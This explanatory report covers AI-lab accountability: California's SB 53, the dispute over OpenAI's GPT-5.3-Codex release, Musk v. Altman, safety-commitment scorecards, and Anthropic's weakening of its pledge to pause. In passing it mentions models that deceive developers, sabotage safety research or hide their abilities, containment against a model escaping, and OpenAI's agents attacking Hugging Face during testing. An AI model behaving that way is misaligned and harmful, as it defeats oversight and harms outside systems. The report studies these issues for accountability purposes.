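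Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months they must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review. The public may never see this material, because the Legislature exempted the incident reports and the assessments from the state's public records law.

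California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported its trial victory over Musk, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be about one millionth of the company's value.

An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators lowered it and also narrowed certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The second change may matter more. A lab could lose control of a model several times and, depending on the circumstances, have nothing to report because nobody was hurt. Regulators would most want to know about those near misses. Anthropic supported the softened bill, which is slight evidence in its favour, although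 the law required little that the company had not already promised.

The law does not specify how cautious a framework must be. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out that developers need only write and commit to their own plan. Before SB 53, a precise promise won a lab some credit and carried little legal risk. Under SB 53, a lab that promises outside tests before every release may owe a penalty if it skips them once, but it owes nothing if it only promised to "consider" them. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to recommend the vaguer promise. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework for the purposes of SB 53.

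Leaders can also rewrite a framework after it becomes binding. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change. Outsiders still get a dated copy of the new text and a stated reason, which is more than they got under Nevada law when xAI dropped its public benefit status.

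The incentive to write a weak framework has one useful side effect. If a lab keeps a strict policy on its website but leaves parts of it out of the framework that California can enforce, outsiders learn which promises its leaders were unwilling to be penalised for breaking. A strict promise in the enforceable framework is better evidence of sincerity than one made only on the website, but the evidence is still not strong because the penalties are so small.

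### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, although the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

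The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this classification also required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

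The dispute concerns both the wording of the documents and the capabilities of the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped worldwide rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The model may therefore not have been exempt even on OpenAI's reading.

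OpenAI may have believed its interpretation. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but its penalty clause has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. The timing counts against OpenAI more than the interpretation does. OpenAI could have clarified the rule months earlier, when no release depended on the answer, but it waited until the report that accompanied the model.

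Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release has become public, so nobody outside the state government knows whether officials rejected the complaint, are still considering it or never took it up. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so the Midas Project cannot ask a judge to settle the dispute.

Another weakness of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its high threshold for harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address smaller harms, but the risk that a model could kill 100 people is catastrophic under the law and still falls below the framework's main threshold.

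### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to the California law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Barmann notes that Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support one.

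Breaking the European Union's AI Act could cost a company much more. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, order changes and restrict sales in the EU.

The Act also sets duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A lab can show that it complies by following an official code of practice. Otherwise, it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

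The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, so the Commission may find it harder to act on that incident than on an unsafe release.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the fullest attempt to make a court decide whether a lab's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, accusing them of shifting to a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

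Two claims against them went to trial. The first was breach of charitable trust, for which Musk had to show that his conversations with Altman and Brockman when they founded OpenAI had created a formal trust for his donations, and that the two had violated it by letting the business leave the nonprofit's sole control. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that they had profited unfairly at the charity's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach through its $10 billion investment in 2023.

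Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder (2026)).

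After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so it could succeed only if the breach was complete, or Musk became aware of it, after early August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023.

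The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground because the facts were in dispute, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but she accepted its finding at once and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies, and the verdict interrupted an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

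The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it, so the verdict is no evidence either way of whether OpenAI's leaders stayed faithful to their mission. Both sides overstated what the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", while Musk wrote that nobody who followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

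Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

Time limits on lawsuits are a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a lab's mission. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over several years, through a new company, a series of investments and a restructuring. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to point to, but by the time the direction is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the step that mattered most. Outsiders who suspect that a lab is drifting from its mission should therefore ask early who has the right to sue and when that right expires.

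### What the trial revealed about leaders' aims

Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents and make leaders answer questions under oath. Musk lost his case, but it revealed more about the private thinking of OpenAI's founders than a decade of announcements had.

The best-known exhibit is a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on an entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. In other entries from 2017, Brockman wondered what would make him a billionaire, and worried that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then switched to a benefit corporation a few months later, their statement would turn out to be a lie. OpenAI was still publicly presenting itself as a nonprofit that worked for humanity's benefit and didn't need to make money.

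These entries show that one founder was thinking about personal wealth and seriously considering a for-profit when outsiders had no reason to expect either, but they don't show that he cared only about money. They are better evidence of conflicting motives than of a plan to deceive, because a man with no scruples would have had little reason to worry in a private journal about whether a statement was a lie.

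The trial also produced evidence about Musk, who now controls xAI. Musk testified that he left OpenAI after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. If so, he objected to more than the existence of a for-profit, which makes it harder to see him purely as the defender of a charity. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla, his car company, though they had an obvious interest in describing him this way.

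Musk's lawyers spent hours on Altman's 2023 dismissal. In a deposition for the case, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever also said that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, so while the memo is good evidence of what he believed, it is weaker evidence of what Altman did.

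Testimony about the present was less dramatic but possibly more useful. Zico Kolter's account of the delayed releases came from this trial, as did an answer by Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards. According to Not For Private Gain, Taylor described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The restructuring agreements give the nonprofit final authority over safety, so it is worrying if its chair thinks of it mainly as a source of grants. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and he might have described it differently if asked about oversight.

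### How much weight private documents deserve

A leader's private notes can be better evidence than public statements, because even a leader who benefits from reassuring the public has no reason to lie in a private journal. Emails fall between the two, since a founder writing to a donor or a recruit may want to please that reader. Trial witnesses also want to persuade their audience, but they can be prosecuted for lying.

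However, the exhibits in a lawsuit are not a fair sample of what a leader thought. Musk's lawyers were looking for the most damaging lines they could find, and OpenAI's lawyers were looking for lines that hurt Musk. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere founder writes something that looks damning on one page in 1,000, and an insincere founder does so on five pages in 1,000. An observer who starts at 50% and finds a damning line on a page chosen at random should lower the probability of sincerity to

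0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.005) ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that a hostile lawyer searches 1,000 pages and produces a damning line. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for the sincere founder and 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99% for the insincere one. The probability of sincerity falls only to

0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.99) ≈ 39%.

A quotation is much weaker evidence when lawyers searched a long document to find it. Outsiders should ask how much material the lawyers had, and read the pages around the quotation wherever the court has released them. People use journals to vent and to try out ideas that they later reject. An entry about becoming rich is more telling if the writer returned to the subject for months, or acted on it, than if they mentioned it once.

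The entries' age also limits their value as evidence. Brockman wrote them about nine years before the jury's verdict, when OpenAI was a small laboratory with no famous product. They are fairly good evidence of why the founders wanted a for-profit, but much poorer evidence of how Brockman would treat a dangerous model today. To judge that, an investigator would want the messages executives exchanged in the days before a disputed release.

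Outsiders also risk judging OpenAI more harshly just because more of its private papers are public. Musk's lawsuit revealed what OpenAI's founders were thinking, but no comparable case has done so for Anthropic's. Amodei and his colleagues may have written nothing embarrassing in their early years, or they may have done so and nobody has yet had the power to make them hand it over. A comparison of the two companies should rely on the kinds of evidence available for both.

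Future lawsuits may reveal less if leaders learn from this one that an opponent's lawyer may read their messages, and so write more guardedly or telephone instead. California's case against OpenAI could still produce newer evidence, because the events are recent and the company's staff wrote many of the relevant messages before they knew there would be a lawsuit. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). About seven weeks later, he complained that OpenAI had handed over little of substance. Now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to order the company to produce more.

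## How to record and score a company's promises

Most of AI companies' safety promises never reach a court, so outsiders have to check for themselves whether the companies kept them, but few do. When sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, the Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people mostly noticed which companies had a framework, and that almost nobody looked at what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

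An outsider can keep a commitment record, which is a dated list of a company's promises in their exact words, with what the company later did about each. This requires no inside access, and one person can do it in a spreadsheet.

### Building the record

The first step is to copy the promise word for word, including any limit such as "where appropriate", which a news report might leave out.

The next step is to record the promise's date and save a copy of the page, then save it again whenever it changes. Some publishers make this easier by logging changes. The log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government published the page on 21 May 2024 and added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025. Without the log, a reader might assume that every company on the list had signed at the summit.

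xAI first published its safety framework as a draft with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the final version of August 2025 left out those thresholds. Anyone who had saved the draft could quickly prove the change by comparing the two versions.

The record should also show who made the promise and to whom. A chief executive's remark in an interview may lapse when that person leaves, while a policy adopted by the board should survive. Customers, investors and governments have different legal remedies if a company misleads them. The record should also include any conditions or end date.

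The investigator should then write down what would count as a breach, before knowing what the company did. Otherwise, their opinion of the company will affect how strictly they read the promise. For example, if a company promises to publish a policy by a certain date, the investigator has to decide whether a draft is enough and whether a week's delay is a breach.

Once the outcome is known, each promise gets one of five labels:

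| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, on time |
| Openly revised | The company announced a change and gave its reasons |
| Silently revised | The company changed the wording without announcing it |
| Abandoned | The company dropped the promise or failed to carry it out, and put nothing in its place |
| Impossible to check | The wording is too vague, or the company has not released the necessary information |

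An open revision may be wise or cynical, but outsiders can debate the reasons for it. According to the copy of the Seoul commitments in the policy database AGORA (2024), the signatories agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach. A signatory that silently weakens its safety framework therefore also breaks its promise to explain changes.

Investigators should include promises they can't check, because a long list of them is informative about a company. It also helps to note why each one can't be checked. If the company is withholding the information, it could fix that by publishing it, but no amount of publishing will make a promise with no clear meaning checkable.

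### A vague promise and a precise one

In one of the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Suppose a company halves its trust and safety team but gives the remaining staff the right to delay products. Critics would call this a breach, the company would say it had empowered the team, and no further fact about the company would settle the argument.

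In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to invent a test for this promise. A company passed if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Many more companies would probably have passed if they had only needed to have a team, so the result depended heavily on the scorers' choice of test. The scorers were more lenient about the promise to protect children. Meta earned that point for working with two child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

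The Seoul commitments included a much more precise promise, to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check that day whether a company had published one. The French company Mistral had signed the commitments but not published a framework, and it still had none in mid-2026. An investigator can label that promise "abandoned" without knowing anything about Mistral's motives or internal affairs.

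Even this promise was precise only in requiring that a document exist. A company could meet the deadline with a framework that committed it to almost nothing, and several nearly did.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The eight commitments cover:

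- attacking one's own models to find their flaws, known as red-teaming
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on what models can do and on their risks
- research on risks to society
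- using AI to address society's greatest challenges

The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not in leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items, or 83%. Anthropic satisfied 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. Apple came last with 4, or 13%, and the average was 53%. The order of the top companies means little, because OpenAI finished only one item ahead of Anthropic and the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations of company and item, or about seven items per company.

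The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The security result is the hardest to interpret, because a company has good reason not to publish how it protects its weights. But at least one company met each security item, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

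High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Every company satisfied the item on reporting what its models can do, but this required little sacrifice, since a company has to describe a product to sell it.

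Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their promises to the White House. The promises were public, but the White House set up no way to monitor them or report progress to the public, and few companies published their own accounts. The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making such a promise, what they have done about each part and whether they would have done it without the promise.

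The scope of the commitments also changed between rounds. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company far behind the leaders would have had almost no obligations under the first version and many under the second.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise had a deadline, so watchdogs could grade companies as soon as it passed. The Midas Project (2025) published its results nine days later. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project also found every company's risk thresholds vague, even at those that had published on time.

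Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, which leaves eight companies without one. Stelling and colleagues list only six, so trackers can evidently disagree even about whether a document exists.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, then examined what the twelve frameworks contain. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve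 a lot by borrowing from their rivals.

Anthropic's scores are already out of date, because the researchers assessed the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can check G42's scores themselves.

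### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

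The table compares the results with those of the two academic studies. A score of 4.0 on the index is an A, and 2.0 is a C.

| Lab | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
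| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

OpenAI gets 83% in one column and 33% in the next mainly because the standards differ. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of doing something, while Stelling and colleagues asked how its written policy compared with good practice in dangerous industries. Customers learn very little from a company's score if the company doesn't also state the standard.

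The index's reviewers graded all nine companies poorly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a D+. The reviewers may be harsh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several are prominent advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin has publicly disputed how OpenAI interprets its own safety framework. Harsh grading is more likely to have lowered every company's grade than to have changed their ranking.

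Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer runs the model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### How weights change a ranking

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each should count. In a hypothetical case, Lab A publishes a great deal but has a poor record of keeping expensive promises, while Lab B publishes little but has a good record of keeping them.

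| | Publishing | Keeping expensive promises | Total if publishing counts for 70% | Total if publishing counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Lab B | 60 | 70 | 63 | 67 |

Lab A's first total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75, and its second is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55. A different lab leads under each set of weights, although neither lab has changed its behaviour. Both sets are defensible. A legislator who needs information might prefer the first, and someone deciding whether to rely on a lab's next promise should prefer the second.

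The same thing can happen with real scores. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four parts of a framework: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. If identifying risks counted twice, Anthropic's total would be

(2 × 26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 5 = 32.6%,

and OpenAI's would be

(2 × 32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 5 = 33.0%,

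which would put OpenAI first.

The AI Safety Index's ranking depends less on weighting. With the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, each one's letter grade is at least as good as the next one's in all six areas, so almost any weighting of the areas would leave that order unchanged. But the reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't test whether those choices mattered.

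### What scores miss

All three scorecards measure companies' disclosures better than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The Future of Life Institute concedes it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues judge only the text of a framework, so a company could raise its score by adding a strict rule it had no intention of following.

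Companies can also earn some points on the index with very little effort, for example by signing the Seoul commitments or answering the institute's own survey. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework, but some of them still gained a little credit in that area for signing a safety pledge.

Scoring companies by the share of promises they keep has the opposite fault, because it rewards those that promise little. A lab that kept both of its two easy promises would score 100%, while one that kept fifteen of its twenty hard promises would score 75%, even though the public got far more from the second lab. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by holding every company to the same list.

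Averages can also hide the change that matters most. Anthropic's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* was 2.64 in 2025 and 2.66 a year later, even though Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development in between. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, since the institute has added indicators and the panel has changed.

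### What a good score implies about leaders

A good score is some evidence that leaders are willing to be watched. Detailed policies and test results give critics material for criticism, and leaders who planned to ignore their own rules would have reason to keep them short. A good score also makes a lab easier to hold to its promises, whatever its leaders intend.

A good grade on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is weak evidence that a company's leaders would give up money or a lead over rivals for safety, because a company can publish a policy and fill in a survey without giving up much of either. The institute hopes to use the grades to press companies to meet higher standards. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. If so, the index may be improving the companies' behaviour, but its grades will become weaker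 evidence of sincerity, since companies may be acting to raise their grades.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because they may reflect indifference, a habit of secrecy or sensible caution about security. A change in behaviour is easier to interpret. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the one in 2026, so its leaders either had more to hide or cared less about the institute's opinion of them.

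The individual promises in a commitment record are more useful for judging intentions than any total score. An investigator can add a column estimating how much revenue, time or ground to rivals the company would have lost by keeping each promise. Most of the entries will be close to zero. The investigator should start with the promises that required the largest losses, since an insincere leader would have had the strongest reason to break them.

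## Promises that companies weakened or dropped

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. This was probably the most demanding promise in any frontier lab's safety framework. Keeping it could have set the company back by months while its rivals carried on. The pledge lasted until February 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for models of that kind. It also committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" already in place, which stop thieves from taking a model and stop the model from escaping.

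The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

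Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could not use competition as an excuse for posing a catastrophic risk. If other companies' models posed one, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did allow looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic encouraged outsiders to treat all this as binding. The policy called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right* that policies of this kind were a more realistic way to get a pause than demanding one immediately. Outside experts understood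 the pledge the same way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that it would update the policy and make "course corrections". A careful reader would have expected the thresholds and tests to change, but would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause.

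### Three revisions before the rewrite

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy three times before it dropped the pledge. In October 2024 it published version 2.0 with a review of the policy's first year, in which it admitted four small lapses. One was finishing a round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed little risk, which is plausible, and few companies volunteer such things. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

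In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before training models at the level below. It recorded the decision in the changelog at the back of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the summary on its website mentioned only a new, more general commitment to reconsider its thresholds periodically. Less than two months later Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so the promise would soon have required it to have defined the tests for ASL-4.

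Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. Eight days after the change took effect, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The argument may be right, but relaxing a security rule just before having to meet it is likely to raise suspicion.

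Anthropic's commitment to pause remained in its policy through all three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised more specifically that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to delete a model's weights if it had no other way to protect them, although it expected to need such strong restrictions only rarely.

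By then, however, Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. Under a footnote added to the policy in October 2024, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. In 2023, Anthropic had used a footnote to rule out almost the same reasoning.

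### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic was under growing pressure by early 2026 because it was competing with several companies of similar strength and its models were approaching the next thresholds in its policy. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating a junior researcher's work, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The threshold after that was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, at which the policy required security good enough to stop theft by foreign states.

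Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could not veto the rewrite, and the directors they had appointed were not yet a majority of the board.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides that commitment into two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also dropped the automatic pause and the fixed lists of safeguards for future levels.

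Anthropic added four things in return. It sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals are "not hard commitments". In risk reports, due every three to six months, it explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances. An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do.

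The appendix is the closest thing left to the old pledge:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches their overall precautions |
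| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | The appendix sets no rule |

The last row is the most worrying, and it may well be the usual situation. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless competitor removes the duty to delay. Anthropic also decides for itself which row applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

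### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The old policy already covered this kind of uncertainty, however. It required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic says it did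 so in practice, and that its real difficulty was persuading governments and rivals to act on uncertain evidence. That difficulty is a reason to be disappointed with the policy's influence on others, but only an indirect reason to drop a rule about Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic cited SL5, the highest security level in a report by RAND, as an example of a requirement that no company could meet alone. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible". The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's own recommendation to the industry for models that can automate AI research is security roughly at SL4, one level lower. The old policy had left open whether models at that capability threshold would need stricter security.

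All three reasons rest on an argument about competition. If the most careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to be ready. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, but leaders of every lab tend to believe this about themselves, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The footnote about rivals had already allowed Anthropic to continue, but it had to invoke that exception publicly or pause. The new policy lets it continue unless one of the situations in the appendix applies, so the more important change is that Anthropic no longer has to explain why it isn't stopping.

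Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, read an early draft and told Time magazine that he understood the change. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A fixed threshold is crude, but everyone can tell when a company has ignored it, while a company that has to make "a strong argument" for safety can usually find one.

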